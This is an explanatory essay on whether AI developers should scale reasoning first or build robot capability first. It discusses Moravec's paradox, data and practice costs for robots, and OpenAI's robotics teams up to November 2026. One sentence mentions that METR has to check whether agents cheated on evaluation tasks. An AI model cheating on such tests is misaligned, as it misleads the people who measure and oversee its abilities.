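# Two routes to superintelligence: scaling cognition first or building physical capability first

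## What are the two routes, and what exactly is in dispute?

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI developers disagree about how to build it, including whether to scale cognition or build physical capability first. On the cognition-first route, a developer scales up abstract abilities such as reasoning, coding and research, and expects them to lead to physical skill later. On the physical-first route, a developer prioritises robots, data from the physical world or models of that world, believing either that superintelligence requires them or that they are the faster way to reach it. The definition doesn't include physical tasks, so a system could be superintelligent and still be unable to change a tyre. People disagree about how long such a system would lack physical skills.

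By late 2026, there was a wide gap between AI's cognitive and physical abilities. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof checkers by the next day.

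These models have done worse with household objects. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) connected the same model to eight physical robot set-ups. The model moved rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, and a single handling trial on a humanoid took over an hour. In a case reported in the Chinese trade press, in 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), putting one pen into a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several newer models a simulated humanoid to control, and in 90 attempts only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

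Robot capabilities are changing quickly, so this description may soon be out of date. The robot-testing company Playground tracks the odds that the leading system outscores a fixed robot model from 2024. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September.

### Cognitive work and physical work

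Here, a task is cognitive if all its inputs and outputs can pass through a computer. Physical capability is the ability to make intended changes in matter. It requires software that chooses the movements and a machine strong and sensitive enough to carry them out. Affecting an economy also requires a great many such machines.

Choosing a robot's movements is arguably cognitive work as well, since it means turning camera images into numerical commands. A strict reader could therefore say that a superintelligence must by definition be superb at controlling robots, and that the only things in doubt are the machines themselves and how many there are. Some of the disagreement below comes from people differing over what counts as cognitive work.

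Few jobs are wholly cognitive or wholly physical. Designing a drug begins as a computing problem, because software can propose molecules and predict which proteins they will bind. But the molecule then has to work in cells, animals and patients, and reasoning does not shorten the months a side effect takes to appear. Running a laboratory mixes the two kinds of work, because the person who plans the experiment and reads the results is often the one who thaws the samples, notices a leaking seal and decides on the spot whether the run is spoiled. Wiring a house is mostly physical. The circuit plan may take an hour, and most of the rest is pulling cable through walls that do not match the drawings.

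So AI that did only the cognitive part of these jobs would speed them up by very different amounts, but it could still raise physical output without robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on growth driven by robots, describes a halfway arrangement in which workers wear cameras and microphones and AI advises them in real time.

### How software moves a robot

A robot has to perceive, plan and move. It perceives the scene through cameras and its own posture through joint sensors. To plan, it breaks a request such as "clean up the spill" into steps, such as finding a rag, going to the spill and wiping. To move, it converts each step into a path for the gripper, then joint angles, then motor commands. The motor loop has to run fast, often hundreds of times a second, or the robot loses its balance or crushes a glass it is holding.

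Engineers traditionally either wrote specialised code for each task or collected data and trained a model on it, according to *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026). Language models were first used as planners. Google's 2022 SayCan system used one to split a chore into small steps, but other software still had to work out how the arm should pick up a rag. Working out the movement turned out to be the bigger obstacle, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

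A year later Google researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs movement commands. RT-2's commands specify the position and rotation of the gripper. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

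Direct control removes the VLA. A general-purpose model specifies the movements itself, although a faster controller usually still runs underneath. Such a model is large, learned mainly from text, code, images and computer tasks, and was not built for one kind of machine. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra set targets for a humanoid's arm joints in one test and walked the robot in another by sending speeds to the manufacturer's walking software. In simulation, Astra succeeded in about 16% of tasks when it specified where the gripper should go and in about 10% when it specified the joint angles. Roboticists often borrow labels from psychology for these layers, calling the slow reasoner System 2 and the VLA System 1, and add System 0 for the motor controller.

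Teleoperation is steering a robot remotely through its cameras and controls. Companies use it to record the demonstrations from which VLAs learn. It can also show whether a robot's limits come from its hardware or its software. If a person at the controls can fold laundry, the hardware is good enough for that task and the missing part is software, so an AI could in principle take the person's place. However, operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their demonstrations rarely show a robot moving a camera to see around an obstacle. Astra, which had only the robot's cameras, used a free arm to get a view of the mouth of a vase before putting a flower in it.

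Practice on real machines is slow, and mistakes break things, so developers also train controllers in simulated worlds before transferring them to physical robots. Some simulators run on hand-written physics. Others are world models, networks that learn from video or other data to predict how a scene will change. With either kind, controllers transfer well only if the simulation matches reality, and cloth, liquids and tight contact are hard to model. Most simulators also pause while the controlling software computes. One test of Astra used a simulated flat where time kept running. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg that had set, but the burner shut off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred.

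### Order, lag and spending

Much of the argument about the two routes conflates three questions. The first is whether cognitive capability at or above the human level will arrive before physical capability of the same standard. The second is whether whichever arrives first will bring about the other within months, or whether the other will still take many years. The third is which of them a laboratory should fund today.

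People who agree that cognition will come first can still disagree about whether to invest in robots now, because that depends on how quickly robots will follow. If robots follow slowly, there is good reason to invest now, since factories, suppliers and new hand designs take years to develop. If they follow within months, a laboratory can leave robotics to its future AI.

OpenAI's recent choices do not fit neatly under either supposition. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group because its general-purpose models had turned out to control robots directly. But a spokesperson presented the change as a way to speed up robotics, and OpenAI is still developing its own humanoid, with a first public demonstration planned for 2027. The company is relying on general cognition to control the robot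 while also paying to develop the hardware. Its budget is also weak evidence of whether its researchers think cognition or physical capability should come first, since OpenAI is under pressure to cut costs and has dropped other projects for that reason.

Whether cognitive or physical capability comes first depends on where one sets the bar. Robot arms have welded cars for decades, but nobody calls that general physical skill. Physical capability is arriving now if the bar is doing a wide range of tasks at all, but it has not arrived if robots must match the speed and price of a human worker. Playground reports that the best general-purpose model succeeds one time in ten on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, and each success takes about half an hour and costs $115.

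### Four positions

The case for robots following soon after cognition rests largely on teleoperation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a comment on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours. Byrnes argues that a true intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI, would produce systems substantially better than people at steering such a robot. For such systems, robotics would be no harder than remote control, so nobody would have to wait for a separate research programme in robot software.

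The argument is much stronger on control than on hardware. Byrnes, who says he is not a hardware expert, supports the claim that the hardware is capable and cheap enough with a brief look into the subject and a half-remembered video of a remote-controlled robot tidying a house. The control argument also has a gap, because an operator who practices for a few hours already has a lifetime of experience using a body.

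The Inference Magazine essay that Byrnes was answering expects slower progress in robotics. It accepts that powerful AI may come first but denies that it could simply "solve robotics". A developer can test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer, whereas improvements to a robot must be tested on a physical robot, which is slow and expensive. Even ideal software would be limited by the robot's hands. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands in the essay's comparison have 17 and 94 sensors. The essay and Byrnes disagree about how much of the remaining problem is hardware, and how much hardware design AI could do in simulation without building and breaking prototypes.

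*当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that Wang Qian, who runs the Chinese company X Square Robot, expects that OpenAI or Anthropic would still have to collect physical data, build simulators and tests, and deal with hardware, which would make either of them just another robotics company. Wang has an obvious interest in that being true, but the list of tasks is accurate enough.

Forethought also expects physical automation to start later and build up more slowly, and notes that even after someone perfects a humanoid robot, producing millions of them will take years. But it does not forecast that robots will stay rare, because it thinks growth could eventually become extremely fast once robots can build more robots.

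In all of these views, cognition can advance ahead of physical capability, but others doubt that it can do so for long. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems trained on text alone will not reach human-level intelligence and need to learn how the world works from richer sensory data such as video. Shen Yujun, chief scientist of the robotics company Ant Lingbo, makes a milder claim in 母's report that robots in homes, factories and public places will keep producing new data about the physical world, which may help to train the next generation of general-purpose models. Neither argument makes robots necessary for superintelligence, since Shen claims only that their data may help, and the sensory data LeCun has in mind need not come from robots. Robots would be necessary only if AI had to act in the world through a body and learn from what happens.

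Needing physical experiments is different from needing bodily experience. Forethought expects some kinds of technological progress to be delayed until the physical infrastructure for running experiments exists. An AI could depend on laboratories for that progress without needing a body for its own learning.

Eric Jang expected general intelligence without a body and general intelligence in robots to arrive at roughly the same time, because he thought they posed the same engineering problems. In a 2024 essay Jang, who then led AI at the robot maker 1X, argued that software runs into a roboticist's problems as soon as it starts to act in the world, even if it only answers customers or orders a car. It has to act without reliable information about what state the world is in, whether its last action worked or how accurate its own judgements are.

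The conclusion depends on that "if" and on Jang's view that the hardware was already good enough, which Inference Magazine rejects. Playground gives some support to the idea of a shared skill. Across 21 language models, it found that the better coders were usually the better robot controllers, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But two abilities can improve together and still become useful years apart, because a household will not accept a robot that fails as often as a model can when searching for a proof.

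## Why has reasoning been easier to automate than physical skill?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and it is still the usual explanation for why AI can prove theorems but struggles to load a dishwasher.

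In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Pure reasoning programs already worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, though a person had to type in the moves. Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

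Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. In *Mind Children* he called it "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". We overlook the older skills because everyone has them.

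Moravec concluded from this that the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robotics, with machines gaining abilities in roughly the order that animals did. He expected robots to first move about competently, then learn, then simulate their surroundings. They would acquire reasoning only in the 2030s, from a separate AI industry that had perfected it by then.

### Erdil's version of the argument

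Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, thought that a skill's age could not fully explain how hard it is to automate. Communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) therefore proposes two conditions for a skill to be hard to automate: evolution must have had plenty of time to improve it, and improvements must have been valuable for survival and reproduction throughout. Communication fails the second condition because communicating well brings little advantage in a species whose other members do it badly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while general reasoning is too recent to meet the first.

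The human genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to record at one byte each. Erdil puts the genome at about 400 megabytes. Two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs would give nearer 750, but either figure is far too small. Erdil concludes that the genome carries only the brain's general layout, its learning method and some basic instincts, and that people learn the rest during their lives.

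If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to one Nvidia H100 chip. Over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30, that is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), the largest AI models had passed 10²⁴ by about 2023. They also train on much more data than a person ever sees. If they have enough computation and data but still can't match people, the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. The evolutionary argument suggests which tasks those are.

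Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find such algorithms. Erdil sets a ceiling of 10⁴⁵ operations, based on physical limits to how much useful computation evolution could have done, and guesses that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He spreads the odds evenly over every factor of ten between that starting point and the ceiling, which gives about a 20% chance of success by 2030, then halves it to allow for errors in the model. The range is so wide that his estimate mostly reflects uncertainty about how much computation is needed.

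The genome step is also open to dispute. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same small genome but concludes nearly the opposite, that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth, which the genome stores in compressed form. A later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, adds that evolution generally favours animals born with as much ability as possible. Foals, for example, walk within hours of birth. If human movement also depends heavily on inherited wiring, a lifetime's computation understates what it took to produce a skilled hand, because part of the training happened during evolution. That would undermine Erdil's estimate but strengthen Moravec's original point.

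To predict which jobs AI will automate first, Erdil suggests estimating how thoroughly evolution has optimised a skill by looking at how much people differ in it after equal training. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. Where the best people are far ahead of the average person, evolution has probably done little to optimise the skill, and AI should succeed at it sooner.

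Readers of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether physical skills vary so little. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players. Another replied that those sports are not ancient skills, whereas walking and running are. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine. But an ordinary chess player given four and a half times as long to think would still lose to a champion. The evidence from robots fits the reply reasonably well. Fortune (2025) reported that humanoids that can do backflips, which most people can't do, often struggle with stairs or a glass of water.

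Erdil's list of early candidates for automation begins with the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. It continues with software engineering, novels, music, digital art, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should take longer to automate. Working in person does not by itself protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists work in person but don't need unusual dexterity.

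Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended this to the whole US economy by having three AI models score about 19,000 job tasks. Management, science and engineering scored highest for exposure, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. These scores show what the theory implies but can't confirm it, because Schaal took the scoring criteria from the theory.

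### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that researchers have repeated Moravec's paradox for decades without testing it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he writes that a test would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plot one against the other. He argues that the tasks AI researchers concentrate on would make a biased sample. They give little attention to the thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image, or to tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. They mostly study tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, like playing football, or the reverse, like searching the web. Anyone who looks only at these tasks will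 conclude that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

He also doubts the evolutionary story. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks, given a complete set of rules. Such programs failed in open-ended situations, where reasoning needs common sense, one of the things that are hard for machines according to the paradox. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, so abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn on its own.

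Narayanan's last complaint is that the paradox is a poor basis for prediction. Computer vision was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from before Moravec's book. Narayanan warns that people who rely on the paradox to rule out a sudden breakthrough in robotics are taking "false comfort". Moravec's own record supports this complaint, since in 1991 he wrongly expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients.

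Narayanan's scepticism about reasoning has held up less well. He called superhuman AI reasoning a myth ten months before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. He could fairly reply that mathematics is a closed domain where a computer can check every step, and his essay does suggest that the lack of such checks holds AI back in law. But closed domains have turned out to include major research problems as well as games like chess.

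Small tests of the kind he asked for now exist, but their results don't clearly support either side. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compares how long people took on 100 puzzles of five kinds with how much text three AI models generated while reasoning about them. Within each kind, puzzles that took people longer also tended to make the models generate more text, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between -0.51 and -0.32. Reaching 24 from four given numbers was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. With only five kinds of puzzle, one unusual kind can change the overall result, and none of the puzzles required physical action.

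*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on long office tasks at a computer, is clearer evidence against a simple reversal. Agents did badly on 76% of the tasks rated hard for people and 44% of those rated easy, whereas a reversal would make the second figure higher. They still did badly on many easy tasks, usually because the tasks required them to time actions closely to what was on the screen or to check several kinds of information against each other.

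Computer use by sight also shows that a perceptual weakness can shrink quickly. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that length was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning. By July 2026, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agents scored over 85% on a standard test of desktop tasks. People had scored 72% on the same test, and the first models 12%. These agents are still weak at longer tasks, and the best completed only about a fifth of those in *OSWorld 2.0*.

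Some of Erdil's argument still holds. The brain shows that about 10¹⁵ operations a second can produce human dexterity, given the right algorithms and perhaps the right inherited wiring, and this is true whichever problems researchers choose to work on. His ranking of jobs has also been fairly accurate for mathematics and software, although models were already improving quickly at both when he wrote. The link between a skill's age and its difficulty for machines is much weaker. Object recognition is among the oldest and most useful skills, yet machines learned it once they had fast enough chips and large sets of labelled images. Erdil's theory can account for this because it also predicts that AI should do well wherever it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But the skill's age and the supply of data led to opposite predictions here, and the data mattered more.

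### Data, practice and checking

The supply of training data would favour reasoning even if evolution had played no part. People had written billions of pages before anyone trained a language model. Robot data, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, has to be produced by running a robot or a simulator. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that one of the main open collections of robot data is about 1/200,000 the size of the text used to train large language models. Images are also far more plentiful than robot data. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) compares a robot dataset of 650,000 demonstrations with a collection of 5.75 billion captioned pictures.

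Each robot demonstration takes a machine, usually a human operator, and time. Operators hesitate and fumble, and there is no common format for recording the movements of different robots, according to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026). The most useful demonstrations show a robot what to do when a grip starts to slip or an earlier mistake has left a cup on its side, but these are the rarest because operators are mostly trying to show it successes.

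There is little data on physical skill because people rarely write down what their hands do. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) argues that this shortage explains the paradox. The company, which builds vision-language-action models for robots, took a list of household challenges from the roboticist Benjie Holson that included using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. It trained its model further on each task, mostly with under nine hours of new data, and the model succeeded 52% of the time on average. A standard vision-language model that had the extra training but no earlier robot training failed every task. Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in this result, but the comparison is direct and the difference is large.

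Holson had chosen the tasks to be too hard for robots, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do. He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensors, but more video demonstrations were enough.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in software. A coding agent that ruins its files can start again from a saved copy, whereas after a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean up and replace it. This may partly explain why self-driving has improved slowly, even though carmakers can record enormous amounts of driving. METR found that Tesla's system took about 20 months to double the distance between failures, while AI's time horizons in software and mathematics were doubling every two to six months. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that plenty of data doesn't guarantee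 fast progress when mistakes can kill people.

A computer can also check immediately whether a coding agent's program passes its tests or a mathematical agent's proof is valid, so a developer can reward millions of successes without a person looking at any of them. Checking whether a pan is clean or a shirt is neatly folded takes a camera and some judgement.

Finally, software can run faster than the physical world. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as online research. A robot trying to catch a falling cup has to act before it lands, however long its software takes to decide. But slow reasoning explains only some of the failures. In *LiveCraft* (2026), agents acted in a game world that normally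 kept moving while they reasoned. Pausing the game between their decisions cut deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time, but agents that worked from the screen still couldn't finish a single stage.

### How much practice fits into a day?

A rough calculation shows why coding agents get more practice than robots. Suppose a robot spends two minutes trying to put an object in a drawer, and someone then needs one minute to put everything back. Two minutes is a reasonable length for an attempt, since people steering simulated robots in *RoboWits* (2026) had that long for each trial and eventually solved all 60 of the tasks they tried. Suppose a coding agent also spends two minutes fixing a small bug, including running the tests, and resetting its files takes no time. If both work around the clock without breaking down, the number of attempts per day is the number of copies times 1,440 minutes,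 divided by the minutes per attempt including the reset.

| Set-up | Minutes per attempt, with reset | Copies | Attempts in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 3 | 1 | 480 |
| One coding agent | 2 | 1 | 720 |
| Many coding agents, short task | 2 | 1,000 | 720,000 |
| Many coding agents, long task | 30 | 1,000 | 48,000 |

One coding agent practises little more than one robot. Nearly all of the difference comes from running many copies, which for software means renting more computers. Matching a thousand coding agents on short tasks would take 1,500 robots and, at a minute per reset, 12,000 hours of human work every day. At 480 attempts a day, a single robot would need about nine months to make 130,000 attempts, the number of demonstrations in the dataset for Google's RT-1 robot model. The thousand coding agents would make that many in under four and a half hours.

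A thousand copies is a realistic number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that about 1,000 runs of much longer tasks should in theory take about a day, but in practice the process takes METR at least a week or two because equipment fails and people have to check whether agents have cheated. The robot's 480 is optimistic, since grippers wear out and someone would have to tidy a drawer every three minutes all night. A simulated robot could also be copied, but the quality of its practice would be limited by the quality of the simulator.

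### If robot control improves without much robot data

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that general-purpose models may now be getting better at controlling robots with little robot data, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions about what should happen next. If a shortage of robot data was the main obstacle, these models should have remained about as bad at this as Physical Intelligence's comparison model. Continued progress would mean that models can learn more about movement from text, images and code than most roboticists assumed. Someone who favours the data explanation could still expect them to struggle where the missing information is about force and touch, as when Astra failed every attempt to insert a plug.

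Erdil's theory allows for more progress, because he expects the first human-level systems to compensate for worse algorithms with more computation. But it implies that robot control should stay slow and expensive compared with reasoning. The slow and costly successes that Playground recorded on its hardest tasks fit that prediction well. If a general-purpose model became fast and cheap at handling objects without much robot data, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

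If progress depends most on easy practice and automatic checking, models could learn useful habits from code, games and desktop tasks and apply them to robots. Models that are better at coding should then be better at controlling robots. Playground found this pattern, but it would also appear if some models were simply better at everything. Progress should be slowest with cloth and liquids, because they are hard to simulate and the results are hard to score.

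Narayanan doesn't predict a particular order, only that a breakthrough in robotics shouldn't surprise anyone. That claim is hard to refute and not much help to someone deciding whether to build a robot factory.

Some of these predictions can be tested by varying mental and physical difficulty separately. *Mind2Act World* (2026) does this with robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one group, the robot has to remember more, such as hidden hazards or the positions of cards, while its movements stay routine. In another, the movements get harder because the load is heavier, the path more awkward or the fold more complicated. Both the evolutionary explanation and the data explanation predict that a general-purpose model without robot training will cope with the extra memory demands but do much worse as the movements get harder. If it held up equally well in both groups, neither would explain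 much about why robots came late, and the cost of practice would look like the better explanation.

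## What have the leading labs chosen, and for what reasons?

OpenAI has acted on both views of robotics at different times. It built a robotics team, then closed it, mainly because robot data was scarce. It later backed other companies' robots and then started a second team. In November 2026 it merged that team's researchers into its work on general-purpose models.

### The Rubik's cube hand and the 2020 closure

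In 2016 OpenAI had not yet settled on language models, and one of its research goals was a robot that could do basic housework. The team hoped to avoid slow practice on real machines by training controllers in simulation, according to 宋's history of the company's robotics work, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026). By 2018 a controller trained this way could turn a block in a physical robot hand called Dactyl.

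On 15 October 2019 OpenAI showed the same hand working a Rubik's cube. During training, the software kept changing the simulated friction, object weights and the hand's properties, so that the controller learned to cope with conditions nobody had planned for. The researchers then put a glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers and prodded it with a plush giraffe. The hand made mistakes but kept going. A separate algorithm chose which faces to turn, and Dactyl only had to turn them.

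OpenAI stopped this research in 2020. Few outsiders knew until 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on robotics for years, mentioned on a podcast that he had disbanded the team. He said that OpenAI made "gigantic progress" wherever it had data, and that many other fields had plenty of it. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that the lack of data "was holding us back in terms of robotics".

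He also had a reason specific to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broadly human-like AI that OpenAI was founded to build. According to *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on self-generated data. Zaremba still believed strongly in that approach for robotics, but thought it lacked some components that AGI would need. He closed the team because other work looked like a shorter way to AGI, not because he thought the robots had failed. GPT-3, released the same year, had shown that a language model could gain new abilities just from a larger training run.

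### Partners, recordings and motors

OpenAI returned to robotics as an investor. In March 2023 it led a funding round for the humanoid robot maker 1X, and in February 2024 it joined a $675 million round for another, Figure. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would build specialised models for Figure's robots, probably based on its GPT models. A month later Figure showed a robot that could answer questions while handing over an apple and putting away dishes.

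Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company had to develop the AI together with its own hardware to solve robot AI at scale, and Figure soon released its own model, Helix. OpenAI would also have needed Figure's cooperation for every round of training, because the recordings of how a robot moves and fails belong to whoever runs the robots.

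By then OpenAI was already rebuilding its own team, an effort Shao dates to 2024. The Decoder reported job advertisements for work on "general-purpose robots" that could help the company make progress toward AGI, which is close to the reasoning behind the physical-first route. But in January 2026 a person familiar with OpenAI's strategy said that none of its hardware projects was part of the core mission, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026).

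The laboratory in that headline opened in San Francisco in February 2025, the month Figure left. Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics* reported that it employed around 100 data collectors and had more than quadrupled in size in its first year. The collectors worked in three shifts, steering robot arms with 3D-printed controllers while cameras recorded them, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). They began by putting rubber ducks in cups and moved on to folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. This work produced the kind of real data that OpenAI's first robotics team had tried to avoid collecting. OpenAI planned a second laboratory in Richmond, California.

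Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly launched OpenAI Robotics on 31 May 2026. Its short-term aim was to make robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure, and its long-term aim was for everyone to have a personal robot. 秦 (2026) reported in *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道，短期内专注研发协助型机器人* that the team had grown out of research on simulating the world, led by Aditya Ramesh, a main developer of Sora, the video generator that OpenAI had recently shut down.

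OpenAI had advertised for hardware engineers since early 2025, and it stepped up this hiring over the summer of 2026. Its website listed 11 robotics jobs in May and 27 in September, with base salaries of up to $500,000. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) reports openings for a gear designer, a motor designer, a supply-chain manager and a lawyer for the robotics business. One advertisement read, "We're a growing hardware company." The supply-chain manager was to find suppliers for prototypes first, and eventually for mass production.

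According to 虎嗅, a company with some of the best general-purpose models would design gears because a robot's body determines what the model can learn. Loose gears change the errors a robot makes in millimetre-scale work, a motor that heats up behaves differently after two hours, and the camera's position determines what the model sees. A company that controls both the body and the model can redesign the body to make learning easier. This explanation is an inference from job advertisements, but it fits what happened with Figure, which kept the robots while OpenAI supplied the model.

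Altman, however, said in October that creating the robot's "brain" was more difficult than building the robot, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot*. He still expects to show the company's own humanoid in 2027.

### Why OpenAI merged the team in November 2026

On 13 November OpenAI confirmed to Shao that it no longer had a separate robotics team. The researchers now report to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The hardware and applied robotics staff joined the division that turns research into products, under the company's president, Greg Brockman. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a reserved booth, which stood empty, at a robotics conference in Austin that week.

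The separate team was "disbanded", but the word is misleading about its work, which 宋 describes as having been absorbed into the company's main line of research. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI stopped the research itself.

The stated reason was that general-purpose models had made the team's plan unnecessary. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had expected to build on video models like Sora. A model that can generate realistic video must have learned something about how objects move, and the plan was to pass that knowledge on to a smaller model that controlled the robot. Then GPT-6 Astra turned out to be able to control robots without this step. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now saw robotics as one more use of a general-purpose model, like legal or financial work, and "no longer a special problem".

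A rival explanation is financial. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The year before, Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests". Robotics was part of these discussions before Astra existed. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into a separate business that could raise its own money. He did not go ahead, partly because OpenAI might still have had to include that business's losses in its accounts.

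Cost pressure probably contributed, but it explains the timing less well. OpenAI was already cutting projects in the spring, when it closed Sora and moved that team's focus to robots, and it more than doubled its robotics vacancies over the summer. The main new development after that was Astra, which came out in September. On 14 October, Nvidia researchers reported that it had beaten the best specialised robot model on a simulated test. Moving staff between departments also saves little money by itself, and several of the robotics jobs were still open after the announcement.

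The company has not said what will happen to the data laboratory or the prototypes. Closing the laboratory would fit either explanation, since a company that trusts its general-purpose models needs fewer recordings. Cutting the hardware work would suggest that the reason was cost, because better software makes a good robot body more valuable.

### The strategic argument for cognition first

A laboratory that wants both superintelligence and capable robots could justify working on cognition first with four premises:

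1. Automating AI research pays back fastest, because each improvement helps to produce the next one.
2. Software copies at little cost. A company can run a new skill on every computer it can rent, but it has to build each additional robot.
3. Cognitive products bring in revenue sooner, and that revenue can pay for more training.
4. Robot skill will follow from general ability without a long research programme of its own.

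The first three premises are reasons to spend money on cognition now, but they don't show that robotics can wait. The case for postponing robotics depends on the fourth premise, which covers only software and not the work of designing robot hands and building factories.

OpenAI's history provides almost no evidence about automated research. Leaving robotics in 2020 worked out well because larger training runs produced better language models and ChatGPT attracted a huge number of users, neither of which required AI to do research. Zaremba's argument about data was also narrower than the first premise, since a field can have plenty of data without its products improving themselves.

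The point about copying is sound, and OpenAI's own experience illustrates it. Its first robotics team could run many simulated robot hands at once, but the real ones broke, and what a controller learned on one hand did not always work on another. OpenAI's later laboratory needed a hundred people to record robot arms doing chores.

The history supports only part of the claim about revenue. OpenAI built a business on ChatGPT without selling robots, and its revenue has grown quickly. But its losses have grown too, so cognitive products have not yet paid for their own development, let alone for robots.

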